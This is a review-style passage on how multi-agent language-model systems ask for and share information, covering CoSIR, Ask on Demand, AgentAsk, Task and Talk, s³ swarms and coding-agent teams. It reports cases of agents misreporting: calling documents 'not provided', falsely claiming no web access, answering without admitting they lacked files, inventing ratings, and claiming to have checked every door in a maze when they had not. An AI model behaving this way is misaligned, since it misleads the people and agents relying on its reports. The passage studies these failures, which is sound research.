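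Sun and colleagues then added four instructions to the prompt: stick to stated facts, ask the partner questions, combine both views and recheck the answer. On the constraint puzzles, this recovered 52% of the performance that the agents had lost by working in pairs. Without the instruction to ask, the other three recovered 28%. The margins of error are wide and overlap, but the result suggests that agents can benefit from being told to ask even when they are already capable of asking.

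Outside such puzzles, an agent may find it harder to recognise what it doesn't know. In *Towards Collaborative Plan Acquisition through Theory of Mind Modeling in Situated Dialogue*, Bara, Ma and colleagues (2023) used recordings of pairs of people building things in a block world, where each person had only part of the plan. They trained models to take one person's view and predict which links in the plan that person lacked and which the partner lacked. On a scale from 0 to 100 that combines precision and completeness, the models scored 71 to 75 for the partner's missing links and only 17 to 21 for the person's own.

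This looks like the opposite of what Peng and colleagues suggest, but predicting a missing link is harder than asking about it. To find the partner's gaps, the models only had to pick from links they could see. To find the person's own gaps, they had to identify the missing links among all possible ones, which amounts to guessing the answers. Someone can ask "how do I make this block?" without knowing which links are missing. Bara and colleagues recommend that agents tell their partners what the partners seem to lack and ask them for what the agents lack.

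Still, an agent has to realise that there is something to ask about. Einstein Puzzles make this easy because the agent can see every object, and it can ask about any it can't place. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, groups of agents made decisions when each agent held only some of the relevant facts. They were right only 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. The groups tended to settle on what everyone already knew, because the agents didn't consider that others might know things they hadn't mentioned. An agent that believes it already has all the relevant facts has no reason to ask for more.

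## CoSIR and Ask on Demand: learning which questions are worth asking

Records of agents at work give some idea of how often they fail by not asking. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) classified the failures in 1,642 such records using MAST, their taxonomy of 14 failure types. Going ahead without asking for a needed clarification made up 6.8% of the failures, and withholding information made up 0.85%.

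These are shares of all failures, so they don't show how many runs went wrong in this way. At face value, failures to ask were eight times as common as failures to tell, but some of that difference may come from the labelling. A reader can often see from a log that an agent acted on a guess, but has to know what information an agent had to notice that it withheld some. Most of the systems also ran on models of the GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 generation.

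Newer models still fail to ask. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied more than 2,500 runs with models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Each agent had its own private documents, and a lead agent could look up the others in a directory and message them. Lead agents often contacted nobody unless the task named the agent that held a missing document. Some then reported documents as "not provided" even though an agent they had never contacted had them. Others asked but filed their work before the reply came, which happened more often in larger teams. The study establishes that these failures occur, but not how often.

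### HiddenBench: when nobody knows what is missing

HiddenBench, the benchmark from *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, tests agents that have no sign that anything is missing. In one task, four agents choose between three places to go in an emergency. They all know that West City has well-supplied hotels and a bridge, and that East Town has shelter, volunteers and a tunnel. North Hill has only a school without privacy, and a mudslide has blocked its walking trails. Each agent also knows one thing that the others don't:

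- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire is blocking the truck.

Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves North Hill and its driveway. But no single fact looks decisive, and nobody tells the agents that their information differs. An agent that doesn't know there is a dam can't ask about it, but it could still ask whether anyone knows more about the bridge, or whether anyone has information that hasn't come up yet.

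People find such tasks hard too. The table shows the percentage of correct choices on three of them.

| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5 | 38.5 | 60.4 |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8 | 23.3 | 73.3 |

Discussion closed about half the gap for people and less than a third of it for GPT-4.1. On the full benchmark of 65 tasks and 15 models, larger groups did worse. Neither larger models nor better individual reasoning reliably helped, but a simple structured protocol for the discussion did.

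The agents could use the facts once somebody had stated them, so the difficulty was getting them stated. HiddenBench doesn't show that agents need to ask questions for this to happen, since four tells at the start of the emergency task would have been enough.

### CoSIR: the value of a truthful answer

To train agents to ask, a designer needs a way to score each question. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* introduces CoSIR, a method that does this in a simple game. Two to four agents have to pick the best of four options. Each option has a rating of −1, 0 or +1 on each of five attributes, and the best option has the highest total. Each agent sees only some of the 20 ratings, and the agents take turns sending messages in ordinary language.

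A program calculates the probability that each option is the best, given what a particular agent knows. It starts with every possible table that has a single best option and treats these tables as equally likely. It then drops the tables that conflict with the ratings the agent has seen or heard. An option's probability is the share of the remaining tables in which it is the best.

The *surprisal* of an agent is −log₂ of the probability it should give to the option that really is best. It is 2 bits at a probability of 1/4, 1 bit at 1/2 and zero when the agent can be certain. Adding up all the agents gives the team surprisal, Φ:

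```
Φ  =  − Σ log₂ P(best option | what agent i knows)

value of a request  =  Φ now  −  Φ after a truthful answer
                       (or 0, if this is negative)
```

Suppose agent 1 knows option A's safety rating, and agent 2 asks for it while agent 3 listens. A truthful answer would raise the probability that agents 2 and 3 each assign to the best option from 1/4 to 1/2. Each agent's surprisal would fall from 2 bits to 1, so the request is worth 2 bits, half of which comes from what agent 3 would learn.

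An answer can also temporarily lower the probability of the best option, for example if the agent hears about that option's poor safety rating first. The request then scores zero, so the agent isn't punished for asking a reasonable question.

The training reward adjusts this value in several ways:

- It counts no more than two bits per request.
- If the asker has already received a report of the same rating, the request keeps only 30% of its value.
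- The program multiplies the value by the chance that the agent with the answer will get another turn. A two-bit request earns one bit if the game has an even chance of ending first.
- A request for a rating that the asker had from the start, or that no teammate has, earns nothing and carries a penalty of 0.10.

The agent gets its reward when it asks, regardless of the reply. Unlike DIAL's agents, it can therefore learn to ask even while its teammates are still bad at answering.

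The program can compute the reward only because it has the complete table and a record of which agent holds which rating. In ordinary work nobody has this information, so the method depends on habits from the game carrying over to other tasks.

### Questions the model didn't think to ask

Even with a reward for asking, the models rarely produced useful questions early in training. This kind of training strengthens behaviour the model already shows occasionally. At each turn, CoSIR draws 16 possible messages from the model, scores them all and picks one at random to continue the discussion. If, say, one message in a hundred contained a useful question, about 85% of batches would have none, and the model would learn nothing about asking from those batches.

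CoSIR therefore adds demonstrations. When the program ranks a request as the best thing the agent could do, an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B rewrites one of the model's own messages to make the request. Other demonstrations come from templates. Each training batch uses at most two demonstrations, the ones the model would be most likely to write itself. The demonstrations are never added to the discussion.

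Language models can already phrase questions, and here they were also rewarded directly for good ones. They still needed examples, which suggests that a two-way channel and a reward may not be enough to get agents to ask.

### Seven tasks outside the game

Each model trained on three rounds of 60 games and was then tested on seven tasks it hadn't trained on. The main comparison is with Outcome-RL, which plays the same games but gets its reward only from the team's final result. The table shows Qwen3-8B's scores out of 100.

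| Task | What it involves | Untrained | Outcome-RL | CoSIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenBench | Choosing when each agent has private facts | 64.2 | 67.3 | 75.0 |
| SILO-BENCH | Computing with data split between agents | 63.5 | 68.3 | 68.9 |
| SplitQA | Combining facts from two agents' documents | 57.5 | 57.5 | 60.0 |
| MathChat | Solving maths problems through dialogue | 78.5 | 79.6 | 82.5 |
| BenchForm | Answering under pressure from peers | 49.8 | 51.8 | 53.1 |
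| Einstein Puzzles | Placing objects from split clues | 3.6 | 4.3 | 6.3 |
| Collaboration Tax | Solving split puzzles in pairs | 35.5 | 35.0 | 38.8 |

(The HiddenBench scores aren't comparable with the benchmark's own average of 30.1%. CoSIR's tests counted the majority vote and let the model reason at length before voting.)

CoSIR's total over the seven tasks was 20.7 points higher than Outcome-RL's, or about 3 points per task. The lead was 23.0 points with Qwen3-4B and 24.9 with Gemma-3-4B. Most single-task differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but similar leads with three models are unlikely to be luck. Models therefore seem to learn more from scores on individual messages than from a score on the result alone.

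It is unclear how much of this comes from questions. CoSIR rewards agents for sharing, requesting and using information, and Outcome-RL lacks all three rewards. No experiment in the main text or the appendices removes only the request reward. Outcome-RL also keeps the demonstrations of questions, so the comparison doesn't show what the demonstrations contributed. CoSIR also improved the BenchForm score, even though agents there give a single answer and can't ask questions.

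The agents' conversations give some further evidence. GPT-5-mini labelled them with the MAST failure types, on three of the tasks and for all three models together:

| Failure | Conversations before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Going ahead without needed clarification | 36.4 | 32.0 |
| Ignoring other agents' input | 26.3 | 22.8 |
| Withholding information | 18.5 | 18.7 |

These are shares of conversations, so they can't be compared with the 6.8% that Cemri and colleagues found, which is a share of failures. The drop in missing clarifications is consistent with agents having learned to ask, but it amounts to only about one case in eight. CoSIR's tests also didn't measure how many questions the agents asked.

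Withholding didn't fall, even though the agents shared more. On HiddenBench, Qwen3-8B disclosed 74.3% of its private facts after training, up from 68.5%. The judge labels each conversation as a whole, so a single withheld fact may be enough for the withholding label. Questions matter most in such cases, because another agent might have drawn out the missing fact by asking.

In one example from SplitQA, the question was which Eminem album includes vocals by the singer who made *Unapologetic*. After training, agent 1 told the others that the singer was Rihanna and that it didn't know which album she appeared on. Although phrased as a statement, this served as a query, and agent 2 supplied the missing fact. Before training, agent 2 had not shared that fact and had named the wrong album, with no support in its documents.

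### Invented answers

A question is useful only if the answer is true, and an agent under pressure to reply may make something up. In CoSIR's game, an invented answer is enough to end the penalty for ignoring a request, but a separate check on each statement keeps this from becoming a loophole. These are the rewards before the training procedure weights them:

| What the agent does when asked | Reward |
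|---|---|
| Gives the true rating | The value of the information (never below zero), minus 0.01 |
| Makes up a rating | −0.05, or lower if it misleads the others |
| Doesn't answer | −0.10 on each turn |

An agent gets credit for reporting a rating only if it has seen or heard that rating, so it gets none for inventing one, even if it happens to be right. It is penalised for silence only if it has the answer. When an agent can answer a question, its best response is therefore the truth.

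However, the game doesn't protect the asker from false answers. Listeners record a false rating like any other, and it can lead them to choose the wrong option. Outside the game there is no table to check statements against, and CoSIR's tests didn't measure how often the trained agents invented answers.

Agents are unlikely to catch one another's false answers. No agent in the runs that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied fetched a document again or repeated a search to test another agent's factual claim. One agent reported that it had no web access because its browser tool was off, although it could have fetched pages with a script. When an agent made a false report of this kind, the others accepted it and stopped trying. Some agents, when asked about files they didn't have, answered from assumptions without saying that they lacked the files.

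The example of aisle 7, with the same numbers as before, shows how much unreliable answers matter. With a perfectly reliable answer, the question was worth 6 seconds. If B's answer is wrong with probability *r*, whether the aisle is clear or blocked, the value falls to:

```
0.8 × (1 − r) × 10  −  0.2 × r × 30  −  2   =   6 − 14r
```

The final 2 is A's average gain without asking. At an error rate of 10%, the question is worth 4.6 seconds, and at about 43% it is worth nothing. Above that, a robot that believes every answer does worse than one that never asks.

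### Ask on Demand: running the team both ways

CoSIR values a question by assuming that the answer will be truthful and that everyone will hear it. *Ask on Demand* instead measures how the actual answer, good or bad, affects the team.

The setting is different too. Three agents attempt the same task in separate copies of the environment, and the team submits the result of the agent that reports the most confidence. Each agent discovers different things as it works, such as a command that fails or a product that doesn't fit the description, instead of being given a share of the information by a designer. An agent can't easily tell which of its discoveries another will need later, so asking should have an advantage over telling.

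An agent that wants help fills in three fields:

- *Need*: the missing fact or lead.
- *Known*: what the agent has observed or heard so far, kept apart from what it assumes.
- *Decision*: what it will do depending on the answer.

The last field requires the asker to state what depends on the answer, which FIPA's conditions for a query left out. Robot A would have to write that it will enter aisle 7 if the aisle is clear and take the detour if not. If it would enter either way, filling in the field would make that obvious.

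A small language model, called the gate, then approves or denies the request based only on the request itself and the asker's own situation. If it approves, the system runs a keyword search over the other agents' records and picks the agent with the best-matching passage. That agent's model writes a reply from the passages found and includes exact excerpts so the asker can check it. The answering agent doesn't have to stop its own work. If nothing matches, the system tells the asker that there isn't enough information.

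The searchable records leave out replies that an agent received from others, so a mistaken answer is less likely to come back later as if it were a separate observation.

The gate learns from pairs of runs:

1. Run the team on a training task until an agent makes a request, and save the state of everything at that point.
2. Continue to the end of the task with the request approved.
3. Go back to the saved state and continue with the request denied.
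4. In both runs, approve each later request with probability 0.5, so that the comparison concerns this one request.
5. Repeat for 5 to 20 pairs, depending on how much the results vary, and average the differences.

A request gets the label "approve" if approval raised the average score, however many tokens approval used. If the scores were equal, it gets that label only if approval saved tokens. Otherwise the label is "deny". Suppose the team succeeds in four of five runs with the request approved and in three of five with it denied. The average gain is 0.2, so the label is "approve".

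One run decides the label in this example, so many labels must be noisy. Training gives less weight to requests with few or inconsistent pairs. The method also needs a lot of computing, 10 to 40 runs of the whole team for each label, but the label reflects answers that are wrong, late or ignored, which CoSIR's formula leaves out.

### Fewer questions, better results

The main tests used AppWorld, where agents work across several apps through their programming interfaces, and WebShop, where they look for products that match a description. The table shows the results with the larger of two task models, Qwen3.5-35B. Token use is relative to agents that don't communicate.

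| | AppWorld tasks completed (%) | Tokens | WebShop purchases correct (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 53.9 | 1.00 | 42.5 | 1.00 |
| Every request approved | 56.7 | 1.13 | 44.0 | 0.98 |
| Untrained gate | 57.5 | 1.11 | 45.0 | 1.00 |
| Trained gate | 62.8 | 1.09 | 45.5 | 0.92 |

On AppWorld, letting the agents ask whenever they liked raised the score by about 3 points, and training the gate added another 6. The smaller gain could be due to chance, because the score of the teams that didn't communicate had a standard deviation of 5.4 points over three repeats. On WebShop, the trained gate beat approving everything by only 1.5 points, or three tasks in 200.

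Besides saving a few tokens, denying questions helps the team, probably because answers pull agents towards each other's leads. The team has three chances to succeed when its three agents work separately, but it loses some of them if one agent's mistake spreads to the others. A further test fits this explanation, since a question can help the agent that asks it without helping the team. When the gate learned from the asker's own result instead of the team's, WebShop success fell to 42.5%, the same as with no communication.

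Whom an agent asks also matters. When agents used the trained gate but asked a randomly chosen teammate, AppWorld completion was 58.3%, and WebShop success was 40.5%, which is lower than without any communication.

*Ask on Demand* also compares asking with telling. Agents that shared their findings at regular intervals completed 54.7% of AppWorld tasks. Agents that put selected findings into a shared memory, a method called LTS, completed 54.4%. Both results are barely above the 53.9% for agents that did not communicate. AgentFugue, in which agents search a common store of notes when they need something, reached 59.7%. AgentFugue and the paper's own method, in which agents seek information when they need it, both did better than the two methods in which agents share it in advance.

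The exception was AppWorld with the smaller task model, Qwen3.5-4B, where LTS completed 31.4% of tasks, Ask on Demand 31.1% and teams with no communication 27.5%. With 120 tasks run three times each, LTS's lead over Ask on Demand amounts to one run in 360. Ask on Demand teams were more likely than LTS teams to have at least one agent that succeeded (38.1% compared with 35.3%), but they more often failed to pick that agent's result. The comparison isn't quite even, because LTS ran in an adapted form without the training that Ask on Demand's gate had.

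The same gate worked in larger teams without further training. With seven agents, AppWorld completion rose from 52.5% without communication to 64.2%. But with nine agents on WebShop, success fell from 46.0% to 44.5%.

### AgentAsk: questions where work changes hands

Many systems pass work along a chain of agents, where one plans, another calculates and a third writes the answer. An early mistake can spoil every later step. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) designed AgentAsk to catch such mistakes with questions. A separate model, the clarifier, reads each message before the next agent acts on it. It either lets the message through or asks the sender or receiver a short question.

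Lin and colleagues based the design on an audit of 824 execution logs, which gave them four types of error:

| Error | Share (%) | A question that might fix it | Fixed by one question in tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal corruption: a wrong value or format | 36.8 | "Is the weight of 900 in kilograms?" | 75.4 |
| Data gap: a missing detail | 29.1 | "Which aisle is the load in?" | 82.5 |
| Referential drift: one name, two things | 27.3 | "Which pallet do you mean?" | 58.3 |
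| Capability gap: the wrong agent for the job | 6.8 | "Can you do this calculation?" | 49.5 |

A data gap is the only clear case of one agent lacking what another knows. With signal corruption, the receiver has a value and no reason to doubt it, so it wouldn't ask on its own. An outside clarifier can ask on behalf of an agent that doesn't know it has a problem.

The clarifier first learns to imitate a stronger model's decisions about when to ask, whom to ask and what to say. Reinforcement learning then adjusts this behaviour. The reward is +1 for a question that needs no follow-up, −1 for one that does, and 0 for not asking. The total reward also includes a penalty for asking too often and depends on the task's final result.

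This is a weak measure of a question's value, because a pointless question also earns +1 if it needs no follow-up. Only the penalty for frequent questions and the final result discourage such questions. The last column of the table has the same weakness, because an error counts as fixed when no further clarification is needed, even if the message is still wrong.

The reward still helped in practice. On MBPP, a programming test, one system got 79.0% right without a clarifier and 83.6% with AgentAsk. With a clarifier trained only on final results, it got 79.7% and slowed down more than with AgentAsk. As with CoSIR, scoring individual messages worked better than scoring only the outcome.

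Across four multi-agent systems and five benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and programming, AgentAsk raised average scores by 3.3 to 3.5 points. Its clarifier was Qwen3-4B. Using GPT-5 as the clarifier gave 4.4 to 4.7 points, which is where the headline gain of 4.69 comes from. In the three systems with detailed figures, the overheads were:

| Clarifier | Added delay (%) | Added cost (%) |
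|---|---|---|
| AgentAsk | 3–19 | 3–10 |
| GPT-5 | 21–40 | 18–44 |

The delay with AgentAsk was thus sometimes well above the limit of 10% that Lin and colleagues give in their summary.

The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, which probably made more handover mistakes than current models would. The benchmarks also give the team all the information in the task, so they test whether questions repair messages, not whether questions bring out private knowledge. Some of the gain may come from having another model read each message. Letting the clarifier comment on messages instead of asking about them would show how much the questions add.

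### Information gained and decisions changed

The methods measure the value of a question in different ways, and each needs something that a designer may not have.

| Method | What counts as value | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues' planning formula | Expected gain in the team's reward | A complete model of the task |
| CoSIR | Fall in surprisal after a truthful answer | A known solution, and a record of who knows what |
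| Ask on Demand | Change in the team's final score | The ability to restart the team from a saved state |
| AgentAsk | No need for a follow-up, plus the final result | Examples from a stronger model |

Surprisal doesn't measure what is at stake. When the chance that aisle 7 is blocked is 0.2, the answer to A's question carries 0.72 bits on average, whether a blocked aisle would delay the robot by thirty seconds or by a tenth of a second. In the second case, the question isn't worth the time it takes. Surprisal also falls when an answer only reassures A. If A already meant to enter and learns that the aisle is clear, its surprisal falls by 0.32 bits, but its route stays the same. This matters less in CoSIR's game, where every wrong choice is equally wrong, but using the same reward for robots would encourage some useless questions.

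*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) introduces Ask2Decide, a test that measures the stakes directly. An agent has to draw up a plan from incomplete records and can ask questions of a person who knows the missing facts. Each task is an optimisation problem, so a solver can calculate the regret, which is how much worse the plan may turn out if a fact stays unknown. For robot A, the regret is 30 seconds if the aisle is blocked and zero if it is clear. The value of the question is the probability-weighted average of the two, 6 seconds.

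Ask2Decide also includes control cases in which the missing fact would not change the plan. An agent that asks about everything will ask in these cases too, which distinguishes it from one that asks only when the answer matters. So far the questions go to people, but the same calculation would work for questions between agents if a solver can find the best plan.

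## Task and Talk and the s³ swarms: when training favours telling over asking

CoSIR rewards agents for good questions. Without such a reward, agents learn to ask only if asking helps them with the task more than other ways of communicating. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) showed this in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* with Task and Talk, a small game that two neural networks could learn to win with or without questions.

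### Task and Talk

The game has 64 objects, one for each combination of four colours, four shapes and four styles, such as dotted or filled. The answerer, A-BOT, sees one of the objects. The asker, Q-BOT, can't see it but has to find out two of its attributes, such as shape and colour. The answerer doesn't know which two.

In each of two rounds, the asker sends one symbol and the answerer sends one back. The asker must then name the two values in the right order. Both agents earn 1 if both values are correct and −10 otherwise. The symbols have no meaning at first, and no gradient passes from one agent to the other, so the agents have to work out a language from the final reward alone.

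Kottur and colleagues trained the agents on 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest. They varied the number of symbols and whether the answerer could remember the first round.

| Asker's symbols | Answerer's symbols | Answerer has a memory | Both attributes right on new objects (%) | At least one right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 25.6 | 79.5 |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 38.5 | 88.4 |
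| 3 | 4 | No | 74.4 | 94.9 |

In all three settings, the agents got every training object right, so their success in training didn't reveal whether they were using questions.

With 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the asker and used its two replies as a code for the whole object. It had 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of symbols for 64 objects, so some objects had several codes. For example, 14 followed by 31 and 40 followed by 1 both meant a filled red triangle. The asker decoded the object and picked out the two attributes it needed.

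This code failed on new objects because the agents had never agreed on symbols for them. *Emergence of Compositional Language with Deep Generational Transmission* (2019), which reuses the game, gives the example of an agent that uses "1" for a solid purple square and "2" for a solid purple circle. If the circle is new, the other agent can't know that "2" also means purple.

But the low score doesn't show that telling is worse than asking. The answerer could have encoded both colour and shape in its first symbol and style in its second. It could then have described any object, including new ones, without listening to the asker. The test measures how systematic the language is, which is only indirectly related to whether the agents ask questions.

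With 3 and 12 symbols, the agents did use a question. The asker's first symbol indicated which two attributes it needed, and the answerer used its two replies together to identify one of the 16 possible pairs of values. The asker's second symbol carried no useful information. A single reply had no fixed meaning, so the agents still did badly on new objects.

Kottur and colleagues suggest that real dialogue seems to need a vocabulary too small to describe everything. *Learning Cooperative Visual Dialog Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which introduced an earlier version of the game, makes the same point. But 12 symbols over two rounds give 144 combinations, more than enough for 64 objects. The agents here asked a question even though they didn't need to, perhaps because a code for 16 pairs was easier to find than one for 64 objects.

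With only four symbols, the answerer had 4 × 4 = 16 combinations over two replies and could no longer describe the whole object. It also had no memory, so it couldn't tell the second round from the first and couldn't spread one code over both replies. The asker therefore had to ask about one attribute at a time, and learned to send Y for shape, X for colour and Z for style. When the object was a filled red square, the answerer replied 2 to Y, meaning square, and 4 to X, meaning red. A 2 in reply to X would have meant purple.

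These were real questions, because different questions got different answers. Most of the remaining errors came from the answerer. In the examples Kottur and colleagues show, its wrong answers were still about the right attribute. They reduced the vocabulary and removed the memory at the same time, so the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed.

DIAL and its successors may mostly inform because their tasks gave agents little reason to ask, or because credit assignment makes asking hard to learn. Task and Talk comes close to the experiment that could separate these explanations. The asker has a private need, the channel is narrow and runs both ways, and no gradients pass between the agents. They still learned to ask, which supports the first explanation. Credit assignment evidently didn't prevent it, at least in a game this small. But the rules made learning easier by having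 the asker send first and the answerer reply, so the agents never had to learn when or whom to ask.

### s³: four agents and four numbers

Language-model agents can already ask and answer questions, so training mainly affects how often they do. In *s³*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) trained swarms, their term for teams of identical language models with no leader, assigned roles or turn order. Each agent can message one teammate or all of them, and decides when to send and when to read.

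In one task, each of four agents receives a private number from 1 to 99. The team has to list all four in ascending order, and it succeeds if at least one agent submits the correct list. Every agent then receives the same reward:

```
reward  =  1 − 0.25 × (share of the team's token allowance used)   if the team succeeds
           0                                                       if it fails
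```

Messages carry no separate reward or penalty, although writing them uses tokens. Eight teams attempt each problem independently. Training then reinforces everything the agents did in teams with above-average rewards, including their messages, and discourages what they did in the others.

Jha and colleagues compared this with two other kinds of training. One rewarded each agent only if its own list was correct, and the other had the model imitate successful teams. All three started with the small model Qwen3-0.6B, which solved 1.6% of the test problems before training. Afterwards, it solved 93% with the team reward, 13% with individual rewards and 35% with imitation.

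With the team reward, the agents gradually settled on broadcasting their numbers about once each. Early in training, about half the teams included an agent that never sent its number, and most of the other teams exchanged direct messages. Later, agents broadcast their numbers repeatedly. By the last 20 of the 200 training updates, a team sent an average of 4.19 broadcasts and 0.03 direct messages.

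This routine came partly from the agents' instructions, which explained that they had to share their numbers and included an example broadcast that gave a number and asked the others for theirs. Training taught the agents to follow the instructions reliably and to drop unnecessary messages.

### What happened to the requests

Jha and colleagues sorted the messages by content and the failed teams by cause. The first column of figures covers the start of training for all three methods combined, and the other columns cover the second half for each method separately.

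| | All methods, updates 1–20 | Team reward, updates 101–200 | Individual reward, updates 101–200 | Imitation, updates 101–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages giving the sender's own number (%) | 71 | 90 | 64 | 74 |
| Messages that only made a request (%) | 21 | 3 | 26 | 16 |
| Failures because an agent never sent a message (%) | 53 | 13 | 74 | 38 |
| Failures because an agent only asked for others' numbers (%) | 17 | 1.5 | 9 | 15 |

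With the team reward, request-only messages, which asked for a number without giving one, fell from 21% to 3%. But 23% of late messages still included the request "Please share your own assignment", copied from the example in the instructions.

Teams whose agents did this more often succeeded less often than other teams working on the same problem. An increase of one standard deviation was associated with a success rate 3.0 percentage points lower under the team reward, 7.3 lower under individual rewards and 9.3 lower under imitation. These are correlations, but there is an obvious reason for them. An agent that sends only a request uses a message without giving its teammates the number they need.

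Questions add little in the number task because every agent knows that the team needs every number. Asking "What is your private number?" can't change what a cooperative teammate should send. At most, it reminds a teammate that has forgotten to share. The same would be true in the lookup problem if A always needed B's whole table. In Task and Talk, by contrast, the answerer learns from a question which attributes matter.

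Asking doesn't save messages either. Four broadcasts give all four agents the complete list. One request and three replies also take four messages, but only the asker gets the list, and it has to wait for the replies. Informing all four agents is useful because any of them can submit the answer. In 71% of the team-reward failures, an agent had all the numbers but still put a wrong one in its list.

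In larger teams, a request could instead be useful for reducing the number of messages. If sixteen agents each broadcast to the others, they deliver 16 × 15 = 240 messages. If one agent asks the other fifteen for their numbers and they reply only to it, the total is 30. This reduction comes from having a single collector, not from learning what that agent needs. If the agents knew in advance who would collect the numbers, fifteen tells would be enough.

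The trained agents had only worked in teams of four, but they continued to broadcast in larger teams. They did much better than the other two methods with eight agents and somewhat better with twelve, but all three methods performed poorly with sixteen.

### Why silence paid

With individual rewards, an agent's own number helps only its teammates. Jha and colleagues describe this as a social dilemma in which everyone would do better if all the agents shared, but each has an incentive to let the others go first. The share of agents that read their messages before sending anything rose to 48% with individual rewards and fell to 0.4% with the team reward.

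Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 broadcast their numbers and agent 4 sends nothing. Agent 4 then has all four numbers, while the others have only three and have to guess agent 4's, so agent 4 is the only one likely to earn a reward.

Agent 4 would have lost little by sending its number, which would have used only a few tokens. But training with individual rewards compares all 32 agents that attempt the problem, four in each of eight teams. Agent 4 scores above its teammates, so training reinforces its silence and discourages their broadcasts. Comparing agents this way adds to the dilemma, because an agent can score above its teammates by leaving them without the answer.

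The results fit this explanation. In the last quarter of training with individual rewards, agents that never sent a message submitted a correct list 5.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% for agents that sent at least one. But when an agent stayed silent, its team succeeded about 6 percentage points less often than other teams on the same problem.

With the team reward, agent 4 gains nothing from being the only agent that has the answer. Its team might still succeed, but only if agent 4 gets the list right. If two agents stay silent, no agent has all the numbers.

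Asking didn't solve the problem under individual rewards. Agents made more bare requests than at the start of training, but the teammates they asked had no incentive to reply. A request also let an agent ask for the others' numbers without revealing its own. Agents made such requests most often in the condition with the lowest success, so frequent questions aren't necessarily a sign of good communication.

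### When individual rewards did no harm

Individual rewards worked well in Jha and colleagues' other task, where four agents search separate copies of the same maze. The maze has 391 rooms and 27 places where the exit might be, and the team succeeds as soon as one agent finds it. Teams succeeded 89.6% of the time with the team reward and 90.6% with individual rewards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Teams trained and tested without messages succeeded 70.3% of the time.

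Jha and colleagues attribute this to the task, in which an agent can reach the exit without help and its teammates' reports improve its chance of a reward. In the number task, by contrast, an agent can't succeed unless the others share information. But another difference is that the maze agents had trained, before reinforcement learning, on demonstrations in which scripted explorers announced which branch they were taking and reported the branches they had finished searching. The results show that this habit survived training with individual rewards, but not that such training would have produced it.

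The demonstrations contained no questions, and the trained agents kept to the same two kinds of announcement. Questions might sometimes have helped. In 32% of failed teams with the team reward, an agent had read a false report that the branch with the exit was a dead end. That agent could have asked how much of the branch the sender had searched, but the answer might have been unreliable. When senders wrongly ruled out a branch after seeing no more than half of it, they still claimed in 65% of their reports to have checked every door.

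These experiments used small models and one training run per condition, so the exact figures could change in a repeat. The direction of the result would probably stay the same, because the difference in the number task (93% versus 13%) is large.

### Coding agents report to their lead

Other researchers have given language-model agents a way to send messages without training them to use it. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) studied teams in which a lead agent assigns work to up to five workers. The teams had to recreate 200 programs by running the originals and reading their documentation, without seeing the source code.

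Normally, a worker received an assignment from the lead and returned a report at the end. In the messaging experiment, any agent could also contact any other while working. The table shows the average number of messages per task when the lead had detailed instructions for planning, writing and checking the program. Sol is the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models and Luna is the weakest. The last column compares each team's score with the same team's score without messaging.

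| Lead and workers | Worker to lead | Lead to worker | Between workers | Worker questions answered (%) | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol and Sol | 14.2 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 74 | +0.4 ± 1.2 |
| Sol and Luna | 12.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 16 | −1.3 ± 1.2 |
| Terra and Terra | 11.7 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 28 | −1.4 ± 1.5 |
| Terra and Luna | 12.8 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 20 | −3.5 ± 1.5 |
| Luna and Luna | 10.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 9 | −7.1 ± 2.3 |

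In the all-Sol teams, 84% of messages went from workers to the lead and only 4% from one worker to another. Most were progress reports, though they also included questions. An extra instruction to treat the other agents as collaborators raised the number of messages between Sol workers only from 0.7 to 1.0 per task.

Messaging didn't improve any team's score. The lead already received each worker's final report, so much of what the workers sent would have reached it anyway. Workers also shared a workspace and could run the original program themselves, so they often didn't need to ask a teammate how it behaved.

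The workers' most common question shows how asking can make up for an incomplete tell. Workers sometimes overwrote the original program with their own version, then asked where to find another copy of the original. The lead's instructions gave the location of a spare, but workers saw only what the lead passed on. The lead could have mentioned the spare in every assignment or waited until a worker needed it. Sol leads usually answered questions within seconds.

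The figures for answered questions are approximate. Samway and colleagues counted any message with a sentence ending in a question mark, and treated it as answered if the lead wrote back before the worker sent anything else. This method would miss requests phrased as statements and count unrelated messages from the lead as answers. Even so, the difference between 74% and 9% suggests that a question's value depends heavily on the agent that receives it. Weaker workers also had trouble sending messages. About half of the Luna workers' attempts failed, often because they addressed an agent that didn't exist.

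### Agents that don't know they share a problem

In the coding teams, the agents knew that they had a common task. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (Eichhorn, Schirmer et al., 2026) tested whether agents would communicate without knowing this. Each run had five copies of one model. Every agent had to predict the outputs of eight hidden mathematical functions and could test each function on only a limited number of inputs.

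The instructions mentioned a shared message board but not the other agents, and they gave each agent only its own score as an objective. In the main comparison, all five agents had the same eight functions but were not told this. They could test each function eight times. A score of 1 is perfect, and always predicting zero gives about 0.5. The table shows five of the 13 models.

| Model | Messages per run | Score without the board | Gain with the board |
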